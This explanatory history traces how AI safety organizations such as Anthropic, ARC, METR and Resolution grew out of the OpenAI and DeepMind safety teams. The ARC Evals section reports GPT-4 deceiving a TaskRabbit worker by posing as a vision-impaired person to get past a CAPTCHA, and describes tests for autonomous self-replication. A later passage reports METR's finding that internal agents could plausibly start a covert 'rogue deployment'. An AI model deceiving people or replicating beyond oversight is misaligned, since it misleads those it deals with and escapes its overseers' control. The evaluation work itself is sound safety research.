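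The students who did start companies also raised less money. When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation rose by one standard deviation, early funding per startup fell by about 20 percent, or $1.66 million. The effects were strongest for deep learning professors and for universities with top-ten computer science departments.

Gofman and Jin thought the main cause was lost teaching. The number of founders fell clearly when professors left four to six years before the students graduated, when many had not yet enrolled. It did not fall significantly when professors left in the three years before graduation, after many students had learned from them. The departures affected master's and doctoral students, who depend most on advanced teaching, but had no statistically significant effect on people with only a bachelor's degree.

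Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. Departures did not reduce the number of students' startups in other parts of information technology, so a general decline at the university was unlikely to be the cause. Winners of prestigious doctoral fellowships did not start avoiding the affected universities. Students did not start fewer companies when the professors' own startups had more money to hire with, which suggests that professors were not hiring away would-be founders. The case for a causal effect is careful, but universities did not lose professors at random, and some unmeasured difference could remain. In a check of four universities, Gofman and Jin's LinkedIn search found an average of only 71 percent of the AI professors.

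The comparison supports part of the argument against the labs, because it shows that when experts leave, the people who would have learned from them can go on to found fewer organizations. But hardly any of the researchers who joined the two safety teams had been professors. Russell, the senior academic who did most to build up alignment research at a university, stayed at his.

The timing also fits poorly. Students in the study graduated four to six years after the departures that mattered most, and AI founders took another 2.4 years on average to start a company. Departures in 2016 would therefore mostly have reduced foundings from about 2022 to 2025, and could not explain why so few organizations were founded before 2021. Even if the 5 percent effect were several times larger in such a small field, it would be small compared with the fivefold increase after 2020.

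The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry published 65 percent fewer papers a year afterwards. The two safety teams still published their main methods, so outsiders could learn a good deal from them, but outsiders missed the daily supervision and the practical knowledge that papers leave out.

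Gofman and Jin counted only startups founded by students when they measured the harm from professors leaving. The 62 professors who left to start companies made up 29 percent of the departures, and their AI startups raised more early funding on average than those founded by people with only a bachelor's degree. A researcher who leaves an institution may stop teaching there but still found a company.

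## 2020 and 2021: the departures from OpenAI and the first organizations they produced

Amodei, Christiano and Olah were among the few people who could plausibly have founded an alignment organization in 2016. All three left OpenAI within a few months of each other, around the end of 2020. Christiano then started the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit. Amodei and Olah helped start Anthropic, which is a frontier lab rather than an independent organization.

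### Who left and where they went

Geoffrey Irving was the first to leave. He was still at OpenAI in April 2019 but later moved to DeepMind, so Christiano had to manage the alignment team in his place. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research.

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, by then its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. That year OpenAI had released GPT-3 and launched its first commercial product, a service that gave customers access to its language models. The group had told OpenAI that their new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman wished them well and said he expected to collaborate with them. Earlier that month, Amodei had told staff at a meeting that he was proud of their work and that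 everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. OpenAI also put Mira Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships, with safety as a key part of the job.

Seven people left OpenAI together to found Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Because of the pandemic, they met in backyards, six feet apart. Besides Dario Amodei and Olah, they were Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Daniela Amodei had been vice president of safety and policy, according to Fortune (2025). Clark had worked on policy, and Brown on learning from human preferences and on GPT-3. Kaplan and McCandlish, both physicists, had studied how language models improve as they get larger.

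It is hard to say how many of the seven were safety researchers. In a recorded conversation that Anthropic published, the founders recalled that OpenAI's work on scaling had been done within the safety team, because they thought forecasts of AI progress would make people take safety seriously. They said they had also wanted larger language models because the existing ones were not clever enough for RLHF.

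Counts of the people who left with Amodei differ as well. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin wrote in the Wall Street Journal in 2026 (republished by To Vima) that the Amodeis and nearly a dozen other employees had left within weeks. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, counted 14 other researchers who eventually followed Dario Amodei to Anthropic. Both figures are compatible with seven founders, because others joined soon afterwards. Even if only half of the dozen or so had worked on safety, their departure was a large loss for a team of perhaps 12 to 20.

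Christiano left OpenAI early in 2021. On 27 April, he wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) that he was now working full-time on ARC. By the end of that month, Leike had come from DeepMind and was leading the alignment team Christiano had built at OpenAI. Daniel Ziegler later went to Redwood Research.

### Christiano's reasons

In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that began on 30 April 2021, Christiano wrote that he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had generally expected to return to that work eventually, and thought OpenAI was not the best place for it.

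Christiano would probably have moved sooner if Irving's departure hadn't left him managing the team. This is the most direct evidence that a job at a lab delayed the founding of an independent organization. But Irving left after April 2019, so his departure can't have delayed Christiano by much more than a year and a half. The delay is weak evidence about whether Christiano would have founded ARC in 2017 if he had never joined OpenAI. At that time he wanted to do applied work.

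The other departures also affected his timing. Many of the people he used to talk with at OpenAI had gone, which made staying less useful to him and gave him more reason to talk with people outside. OpenAI was also reorganizing its safety work, and he felt it was a good time to change his team's management, although he admitted that this might have been a rationalization. He was reluctant to speak for the others who had left.

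Christiano still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to apply alignment methods to the most advanced models, and suggested they also consider DeepMind and Google. He was tentative because he no longer followed events there closely. He could have declined to recommend his old employer, though departing managers do have reasons to be polite. He seems to have changed his mind more about what he should work on than about whether labs needed safety teams.

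### The Anthropic founders' reasons

The founders' explanations have become more critical of OpenAI over time. In March 2022, about a year after starting Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei said in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed with one another. They were betting that making models larger was a big part of the path to AGI, and that safety research should be designed around that. They had been pursuing this bet inside a larger organization, and decided they would rather have one wholly devoted to it. Neither of them criticized OpenAI in this explanation.

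Dario Amodei gave a similar account in a July 2023 interview that appeared in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said his group had believed more strongly than most people at OpenAI that models would keep improving almost without limit as developers gave them more computing power, and that this would not give the models good values, so somebody also had to work on alignment. The group's members trusted each other and wanted to work together.

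Amodei was blunter in early 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted the argument about scaling, but the group that left thought such an important technology had to be built in the right way and "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He declined to go into detail.

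Daniela Amodei has kept to a milder account of the departures. She told Stanford business students that the founders were "running towards something" rather than away from something (McDowell, 2026).

The 2020 farewell's talk of a shared goal is hard to reconcile with the 2025 criticism of OpenAI's leaders. Both statements deserve some suspicion, since a departing vice president has good reason to be gracious, as does the head of a rival company to describe the competition as careless.

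Journalists have added reasons that the founders did not mention. Fortune reported that they left partly because they thought OpenAI emphasized commercial products too much. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes a fundamental disagreement over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilization. In Hao's account, Amodei thought Altman had not been open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and told people what they wanted to hear. Amodei thought this behavior, which would be ordinary for an executive at most companies, could endanger humanity.

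Hagey and Jin, who interviewed current and former employees of both companies, accept that safety was a reason but give much more weight to power, credit and personal conflict. They trace the trouble to a debate in early 2016 at the group house where the Amodeis lived. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted AI developers to tell the whole American public what was coming, while Dario Amodei thought they should tell the government first. In 2017, after Amodei had joined OpenAI, he considered quitting over Brockman's idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on Altman's promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. The Amodeis later kept Brockman off the language model project. Dario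 Amodei also felt he got too little recognition, and in early 2020 Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied.

When Altman went to Amodei's house late in 2020 to ask him to stay, Amodei said that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. Both conditions were about control, with no mention of safety. Someone who distrusted Altman's judgement on safety would have wanted the same conditions, though, so they don't show that Amodei cared more about control than safety.

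A memo Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI is better evidence because it predates the two companies' rivalry, though Hagey and Jin only summarize it. He distinguished "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, from "public good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company, and his ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. The memo fits OpenAI's remark in December 2020 that the group wanted to do less product development.

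Court records have added little about these departures. DW reported that in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who said Altman was not trustworthy. Their testimony is consistent with Hao's description of Altman, but it concerns his honesty in general and does not establish why a particular group left in 2020.

Amodei's group probably had a real disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about strategy, and bad personal relations made it impossible to settle. Worry about safety can't be the whole explanation, because Christiano was also worried about AI and had worked closely with many of the people who left, yet he was still sending applicants to OpenAI four months later.

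### A nonprofit for theory and a company for large models

ARC was very different from Anthropic. Christiano hoped to hire perhaps two researchers in 2021, mainly for theory. If things went well, he expected ARC to double in size every year or two, and he would have been surprised if it stopped growing before it reached ten people. ARC first aimed to find an alignment method that worked well in practice and that labs could adopt immediately. Christiano planned to publish it, discuss it with people at the labs and advise them on using it. He thought there was about an even chance of finding a method that looked on paper as if it should work for very powerful systems. Most people around him doubted he would, but were happy for him to try.

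ARC could do all of this without training a large model. Christiano could influence labs from outside, partly because he had worked in one and knew many of the people he would have to persuade.

Anthropic planned to train large models itself and do safety research on them. Daniela Amodei told the Future of Life Institute that work on capabilities was central and that safety research was organized around it. For example, while some researchers trained a language model, others would try to understand how it worked internally or use human feedback to improve its answers.

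The founders argued that small models are a poor guide to the safety problems of large ones. When a small model cannot answer a question, it may produce obvious nonsense, while a larger one may give a false answer that sounds right and repeat it until someone rephrases the question. Dario Amodei explained that a model's errors in predicting the next word fall by about the same amount each time its size doubles, but specific abilities can appear suddenly. A model with 5 billion parameters always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion gets 70 or 80 percent of such sums right. He thought studying these jumps might prepare researchers for sudden changes in much more powerful systems.

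The cost of large models is also the main reason a nonprofit would have struggled. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group had measured the scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that the trends would continue for models costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. Donors could not have paid for models that expensive. Hao reports that funding for AI safety research connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, rose above $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022. At $100 million a year, a single billion-dollar model would have used up ten years of donations to the whole field.

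OpenAI had made the same calculation in 2019, when it set up its capped-profit company. Amodei's group disagreed with OpenAI about products but did not object to making money. Even the memo's ideal company was one-quarter market. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford students that the founders expected AI to create a great deal of economic value and intended Anthropic to be a commercial entity, but took a while to find the right legal form (McDowell). They chose a public benefit corporation, which has more legal protection from its shareholders if it puts a stated public purpose ahead of profit. When a participant at another Stanford event asked what Anthropic owed its investors, she pointed to this structure, according to Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024). The protection allows directors to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but does not guarantee that they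 will.

One objection to founding Anthropic is that it added another competitor to the race that critics had accused OpenAI of starting. Christiano had warned in 2018 that agreements between AI developers become harder to reach as the number of developers grows. Amodei himself had said in 2017 that building trust between OpenAI and DeepMind would be harder if there were many labs.

By 2022 Amodei could reply that large language models were no longer rare. DeepMind, Google and developers in China, South Korea and Israel all had them, so one more developer mattered less than it would have in 2016. But Anthropic was likely to become a stronger competitor than the average newcomer, because its founders had helped build GPT-3 and had been among the first to see how far scaling might go.

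Dario Amodei also compared large models to infrastructure, such as a computing cluster or an office. He thought the models themselves were neutral and that what mattered was what researchers did with them. This is the least convincing part of the case, because a more capable model, unlike a new office, might bring dangerous AI closer, particularly if rivals respond by building their own.

The argument for studying large models is much better, especially for Olah's work on understanding networks, because a researcher who can only query a model over the internet cannot examine its internal calculations. But it shows only that some safety researchers need access to such models, which they could also have sought by staying at OpenAI or by founding a nonprofit and negotiating with a lab. The founders had already given up on staying at OpenAI, and nobody knows whether a lab would have given a group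 of former employees full access in 2021.

### Why successful firms produce spinoffs

People have long left leading companies to found rivals, which economists call spinoffs. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) reports that spinoffs make up more than 20 percent of new entrants in many innovative industries. Spinoffs tend to do better than other startups, and the best firms produce the most of them.

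Fairchild Semiconductor is the classic case. Eight employees of another company founded it in 1957, and it became an industry leader and produced 24 spinoffs. Two groups left when its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the full potential of integrated circuits. Moore later grew frustrated too, and in 1968 he left with Robert Noyce to found Intel.

Economists had three main explanations for spinoffs:

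- An employee makes a valuable discovery and keeps it from the employer, expecting too small a reward for sharing it.
- The employer knows about an idea but has less use for it than a new firm would, perhaps because it is far from the employer's main business.
- Employees learn how to compete in the industry at a successful firm, then use that knowledge to start their own.

Klepper and Thompson thought these missed what had happened in many of the cases they studied, where senior people disagreed about technology or management and the losing side left. Their model starts with a firm that has to choose a strategy *x*. The best strategy is *θ*, but nobody knows what it is. The value of the firm is

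*v* = *A* − (*x* − *θ*)²

where *A* is what the firm would be worth if it chose perfectly. Each manager has a best guess about *θ*, and the firm adopts an average of these guesses, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager whose guess differs from the firm's strategy by Δ believes that the firm is losing Δ² in value. The manager leaves to start a new firm once Δ² is at least *k*, the cost of organizing one.

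Suppose five managers have to decide how much of a lab's effort should go to public-good research, on a scale from 0 to 10. Four think the best answer is 2, and the fifth thinks it is 7. If they have equal influence, the lab chooses the average, 3. The fifth manager's loss is then (7 − 3)², or 16, and this manager leaves if the burden of founding a new lab is 16 or less. With 60 percent of the influence, the same manager could move the lab to 5. The loss would then be only 4, and the manager would leave only if the burden were 4 or less.

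Sensible people who share all their information and trust each other's judgement equally should end up agreeing. To explain why managers still disagree, Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager has better information than the others, who don't realize it. If this manager's evidence is twice as precise as anyone else's, the manager rightly gives it twice the weight, while the colleagues weight everyone's evidence equally.

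Managers begin with the same guess, so they don't disagree at first. Their disagreement grows as they gather different evidence, then shrinks once they have so much that all their averages are close to the truth. The model therefore predicts that spinoffs are most common in a firm's middle years. In several industries, the spinoff rate does rise until a firm is about 14 years old, then falls. It also tends to rise around the time another company buys the firm or a new chief executive arrives.

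In the model, the person who leaves really does know better, an assumption that flatters founders. Other economists, and Klepper and Thompson in earlier work, explained disagreements by assuming instead that everyone is overconfident. People leave under either assumption, so Anthropic's existence is no evidence that its founders were right about OpenAI.

### Which departures fit the model

Anthropic fits this pattern well. OpenAI was five years old and a leader in its field. Altman had replaced Musk as its dominant figure in 2018, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 without buying the company. Amodei wanted a different strategy but had too little influence to get it adopted. He sought more influence by demanding to report to the board, and left when he did not get it.

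The model also helps explain why Dario Amodei left in 2020 and not in 2017, when, according to Hagey and Jin, he was already angry enough to consider it. By 2020, founding a lab was much easier for him because he had a record with GPT-2 and GPT-3 that could attract investors, and a group that had worked together for years. According to Daniela Amodei, she and her brother had between them managed all five of the other founders. His years at OpenAI had given him most of what he needed to start a competitor, which is the third of the older explanations.

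Personal conflict is not in the equation, but it is common in the cases the equation is based on. Klepper and Thompson attribute five of the 13 leading Silicon Valley spinoffs they list at least partly to strategic disagreements, seven to conflicts with management (some over stock options), and one to personal tensions. The founder of National Semiconductor left Fairchild partly because he felt he was not getting enough recognition, much as Amodei did at OpenAI. Daniela Amodei's distinction between running towards something and running away also matters less than it seems, because the model represents both as the same gap between the strategy a manager wants and the one the firm has chosen.

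Thompson and Chen (2011) add that many spinoffs continue an old idea that the parent firm is abandoning. This partly describes Anthropic, whose founders thought they were keeping to OpenAI's original concern for safety while OpenAI turned towards products.

Christiano fits the model less well. He disagreed with people around him about the prospects for theory, but there is no sign that he lost an argument with OpenAI's management, and he approved of what his old team was doing. The second of the older explanations fits him better, because theoretical work was worth less to OpenAI than to a new organization built for it. The model also treats each manager's decision separately, but Christiano left partly because so many of his colleagues had gone.

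Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and Leike from DeepMind to OpenAI, and neither founded an organization when he left. Because the two labs were competing for experienced alignment researchers, someone unhappy at one could get a similar job at the other without raising money or hiring a team.

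## 2021 to 2026: how far the new organizations descend from the lab safety teams

ARC began in April 2021 as a small theory group. That December, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published its first major report, on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the security cameras will show. If a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the AI could know that the diamond was gone while its owners saw nothing wrong. The owners would need a way to train the AI to tell the truth even when they could not check its answers. ARC could work on this problem without a lab's models, but it needed them for its next project, which became METR, the clearest case of an independent organization that grew out of a lab safety team.

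### From ARC to METR

Beth Barnes, who ran the project, had worked at both labs. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. At OpenAI she evaluated scalable oversight methods and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release. She told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that she left OpenAI for ARC in the summer of 2022. There she and Christiano tried to work out what a careful lab should do and how tests of its models should affect its decisions.

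The team, which called itself ARC Evals, concentrated on "autonomous replication". A model with this ability could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team tested models on basic tasks that replication seemed to require, such as installing a language model on a server. A typical test went like this:

1. The testers give the model a task and explain its tools, which let it run code on a remote server and control a browser.
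2. The model proposes its next action.
3. If the action is safe and legal, the testers carry it out and show the model the result. If it could do harm, they simulate the result. When the model sends an email, for example, a researcher intercepts it and writes the reply.
4. The model proposes another action, and so on. If it gets stuck, the testers make small changes to the setup and see whether it then succeeds.

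OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude. In one test, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. With a researcher supervising, it hired a worker on TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. In March 2023 ARC concluded that the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it had tested did not seem able to replicate themselves and become hard to shut down.

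That conclusion depended on several assumptions. The team had not retrained the models to fix their weaknesses, and Barnes told Filan that it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. But the team had also forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get more out of GPT-4 than the team had, and the public's discoveries fell at the low end of those forecasts.

METR announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December that it was becoming a separate nonprofit under its new name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Christiano was a technical advisor and board member for a time, but METR's *Paul Christiano* page now lists him as no longer affiliated.

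### What METR got from the labs

Barnes's experiments at OpenAI, in which people judged debates, had taught her how badly people can misunderstand a question. That experience was useful because tests of AI models go wrong in similar ways. METR once asked a research engineer from Anthropic to try a task meant for AI systems. The engineer spent the whole time on an ambitious solution that did not work and scored zero. If METR had used that score as the human standard, it would have greatly underestimated how well people could do the task.

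The team's contacts mattered most for policy. From late 2022 Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk worked on what became responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which test results would make it add safeguards or stop building more capable models. They first considered a detailed standard for every lab, but the labs differed too much. Google, for example, already had teams and secure machines for protecting sensitive data, while OpenAI would have had to build much of this from scratch. So they encouraged each lab to set its own limits and hoped public pressure would tighten them. Christiano discussed the idea with Anthropic, which published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and DeepMind later published similar ones. Barnes thought the emphasis on firm limits came mostly from her team but acknowledged that Anthropic had developed some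 of the ideas independently.

It is less clear that the team needed former lab employees to get access to models. OpenAI invited it to test GPT-4 as part of a general program that included more than 50 outside experts. A lab background probably helped ARC's team get access early, when few outsiders were asking for it and nobody had an established way of doing such tests. That background was no longer necessary by 2024, when Apollo Research, whose chief executive came from a university, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

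Barnes's lab background also created conflicts of interest. When she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company and not to disclose that the agreement existed. She told Filan that she had understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism, and had largely forgotten about it. She also owned OpenAI equity, 80 percent of which she pledged to charity. She sold all of it in 2023, so for about a year she tested OpenAI's models while holding a financial interest in the company. There is no sign that this affected the results, but it is a good reason for an evaluator to have stricter rules.

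METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs, although it uses a large amount of free computing on the companies' models. In 2024 Barnes said that nobody should think of METR as overseeing the labs, because they had no obligation to give it access and usually made it promise confidentiality. By 2026 it had much more access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without people knowing. METR still needs the companies' cooperation for work like this, so it is more independent in its finances than in its research.

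### From the labs into government

While he ran ARC, Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. He also joined the advisory board of the British government's AI taskforce in 2023.

In April 2024 he moved into government himself, as head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). A month earlier, press reports based on anonymous sources had described NIST employees threatening to resign over his expected appointment because they thought his ties to effective altruism might damage the institute's objectivity and integrity. He stayed on when the government turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and worked on testing frontier models, including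 for abilities that matter to national security.

Geoffrey Irving took a similar path in Britain. He led the Reflection team at OpenAI and later the Scalable Alignment team at DeepMind, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He left DeepMind in December 2023 to become research director of the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), since renamed the AI Security Institute, and started work the following April. Irving gave two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that very few senior researchers were doing technical work connected to policy. He also said he was relieved to no longer worry that his safety work at the labs was speeding up AI.

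At AISI, Irving built up research on safety cases, structured arguments that a particular AI system is safe enough to use. He co-wrote a 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate, the method he had proposed at OpenAI in 2018. Other AISI leaders also came from labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team, according to AISI.

Both institutes belong to governments, so they are not independent organizations in the sense used here, and neither man founded his institute. But the institutes, which did not exist in 2016, gave experienced people from the labs a place to do technical safety work.

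### Two returns to nonprofit research in 2026

When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed that most of the safety research he wanted to do would fit better inside a lab. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026) he called this "a bad take". Some research needs a lab, such as experiments that train the largest models or examine their internal calculations. Irving thought that people at labs easily come to see such work as the only research that matters, partly because of groupthink, and admitted he had done so himself.

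He then helped found a nonprofit that is trying to do theoretical alignment research on a much larger scale. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) reported its launch in June under its original name, Sequent. Now called Resolution, it combines researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. It planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders hope to find theoretical reasons to trust a system before anyone builds it, and to have AI models do much of the research.

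The founders considered joining a lab instead, which would have made it easier to get models and computing power. They said they stayed out partly because they might find only evidence that alignment is very hard, in which case "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also thought that safety research at the labs had narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that anyone who joined to try something else would feel drawn to more urgent work. Amodei and Leike had said almost the reverse in 2017 and 2018, that experiments were the neglected approach and a lab was the best place to do them.

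Resolution soon received a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, though $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. The grant is about 24 times what the whole field spent in 2016, which was about $6.6 million. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. A researcher who hesitated to leave a lab in 2016 because funding might take a year or two to arrive would have had little reason to do so in 2026.

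Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. ARC now wants to explain how neural networks work well enough to predict what they will do. Mathematicians can calculate that about one in 21 numbers near a billion is prime without testing any of them. But when a language model is given a large set of random mathematics problems, the only way to find out how many it will solve is to run it and count. ARC hopes to predict such results from the model's internal workings, then predict how the model will behave in situations that were not in its training, and use those predictions to train it better.

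Christiano put the chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. He still thought it was worth having as a backup, because he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods would fail before AI became broadly superhuman. He thought his 2016 essay on prosaic AI was still a good description of the AI of 2026, but said that he had underrated scientific understanding compared with inventing new training methods. This change of view makes the work he left OpenAI to do in 2021 look more important, though he was recruiting for ARC when he wrote about it.

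In September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board. He also joined the board's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. According to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining that board too. He was still a senior technical advisor at CAISI, and agreed to take no part in its model evaluations or in any of its work concerning OpenAI.

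OpenAI does not own or control ARC, but Christiano, while running a nonprofit, now has some of the inside influence he wanted in 2018. Leaving OpenAI in 2021 did not shut him out, though someone without his history there might not have received the same invitation. The appointment also gives him a duty to OpenAI's nonprofit that could make it awkward for him to criticize the company in public.

### Where the founders came from

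The table covers 14 organizations founded from 2021 to 2026 that work on alignment, evaluate AI systems or study their risks. It sorts each organization by the background of its most prominent founders. "Original lab teams" means the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind from 2016 to 2020. "Other lab staff" means people who joined a lab later or worked outside those teams.

| Organization | Started | Main founders | Earlier workplace | Group |
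|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Chris Olah and four others | OpenAI | Original lab teams |
| ARC | 2021 | Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Original lab teams |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas and others | MIRI (Shlegeris) | Nonprofits or universities |
| FAR.AI | 2022 | Adam Gleave, Karl Berzins | CHAI at Berkeley (Gleave) | Nonprofits or universities |
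| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, Oliver Zhang | Berkeley, Stanford | Nonprofits or universities |
| Conjecture | 2022 | Connor Leahy, Sid Black, Gabriel Alfour | EleutherAI, a volunteer group (Leahy and Black) | Others |
| Palisade Research | About 2023 | Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic | Other lab staff |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Marius Hobbhahn and others | University of Tübingen (Hobbhahn) | Nonprofits or universities |
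| METR | 2023 | Beth Barnes | OpenAI, then ARC | Original lab teams |
| Truthful AI | By 2024 | Owain Evans | FHI at Oxford | Nonprofits or universities |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | OpenAI (Sutskever and Levy) | Other lab staff |
| Transluce | 2024 | Jacob Steinhardt, Sarah Schwettmann | Berkeley, MIT | Nonprofits or universities |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Other lab staff |
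| Resolution | 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and others | DeepMind, then AISI (Irving); Timaeus (Murfet) | Original lab teams |

The main founders of four of the 14 new organizations came from the original lab safety teams, three from other lab staff, six from nonprofits or universities, and one from elsewhere. So half of the organizations had a main founder who had worked at a frontier lab, but fewer than a third had one from the teams whose hiring may have kept people from starting organizations earlier.

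Eleven of the 14 are independent organizations doing technical research, and three of those came from the original teams: ARC, METR and Resolution. The rest of the 14 are Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, which are companies that develop AI, and the AI Futures Project, which mainly makes forecasts.

Of those three, only ARC had a founder who went straight from one of the original teams to a new independent organization, so on a strict reading it is the only one of the 11 organizations that came from those teams. Barnes had been on OpenAI's team, but she started the project that became METR inside ARC, so METR is also a spinoff of a nonprofit. Irving was the only one of Resolution's seven initial founders from the original teams, and he had spent the previous two years in government.

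On a generous reading, five of the new organizations descended from the lab safety teams. Shlegeris came to Redwood from MIRI, but he had co-written the 2018 paper on iterated amplification with Christiano and Amodei. Steinhardt, then at Stanford, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with several people who worked on safety at OpenAI. These links are signs of influence, but it would be a stretch to call either organization a lab spinoff.

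Anthropic descends from the original safety teams through Amodei and Olah, though not all of its founders had worked on safety. Sutskever and Kokotajlo both left OpenAI in the 2024 wave of departures. Sutskever had been there from the beginning, but he led its research in general and began working on alignment full-time only in 2023. Kokotajlo joined after 2020.

The table covers only some organizations and favors well-known ones. By 2025, around 70 organizations had worked on technical AI safety, including older ones and groups inside companies and universities. The table omits smaller newcomers such as Timaeus. Few of these are known to have come from a lab, so the original teams would probably account for a smaller share of a complete list.

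Three in 11 is also about the share one would expect from the size of those teams. They had perhaps 21 to 35 researchers in 2019, when the whole field probably had about 50 to 100, so their former members founded independent organizations roughly in proportion to their numbers, or somewhat less often. These figures are all rough, but they don't support the idea that lab experience made people unusually likely to start an independent organization.

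Although most founders came from elsewhere, a few people from OpenAI's original team ended up leading some of the best-funded organizations in the field. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Resolution received its $160 million in a single grant. Anthropic is far larger than every other organization in the table except perhaps Safe Superintelligence.

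### Influence without founding

The labs also influenced the new organizations through people who did not found them. Redwood hired Daniel Ziegler, who had learned to train language models from human feedback at OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, is ARC's vice president of research. Karnofsky, who had been on OpenAI's board, advised Barnes's project while it was part of ARC.

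People outside the labs had similar influence. Shlegeris, whom AISI names as Redwood's founder and chief executive, is an expert advisor to the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research that AISI created. An organization should not be counted as a lab's descendant merely because a lab researcher advised it, just as the projects the fund supports are not counted as spinoffs of Redwood.

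Labs have also begun to pay for outside research. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, arguing that no single organization could make AGI safe and that outsiders could try ideas the labs were not pursuing. Such funding could support new groups, but it also gives a lab some goodwill among researchers who might otherwise criticize it. Resolution's founders expect much larger sums from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich at Anthropic. METR's rule against donations from lab employees would keep it from accepting some of that money.

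### Other reasons for the rise after 2020

Four technical alignment organizations besides ARC and METR started from 2021 to 2023, or 1.3 a year, counted the same way as for 2016 to 2020. That is still more than three times the earlier rate, so most of the rise must have had other causes.

New money was one reason these organizations could start. Christiano could start ARC without a large institution behind it, and Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 in March 2022. ARC also received $1.25 million from the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. ARC later said it would return the money. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI started in 2022, when money was easiest to get. But Apollo and METR became organizations in 2023, after FTX's money had disappeared, so founders did not depend on FTX alone.

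Better language models probably mattered more. The tests that Barnes's team ran would have been pointless in 2017, when no model could have planned how to rent a server or hire a worker. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and people outside the labs could then study a capable model without training one. EleutherAI, where two of Conjecture's founders had worked, released models that anyone could download and whose internals anyone could examine. Lack of access had kept small groups from doing much of the most interesting experimental work, but by 2022 it was a much smaller obstacle.

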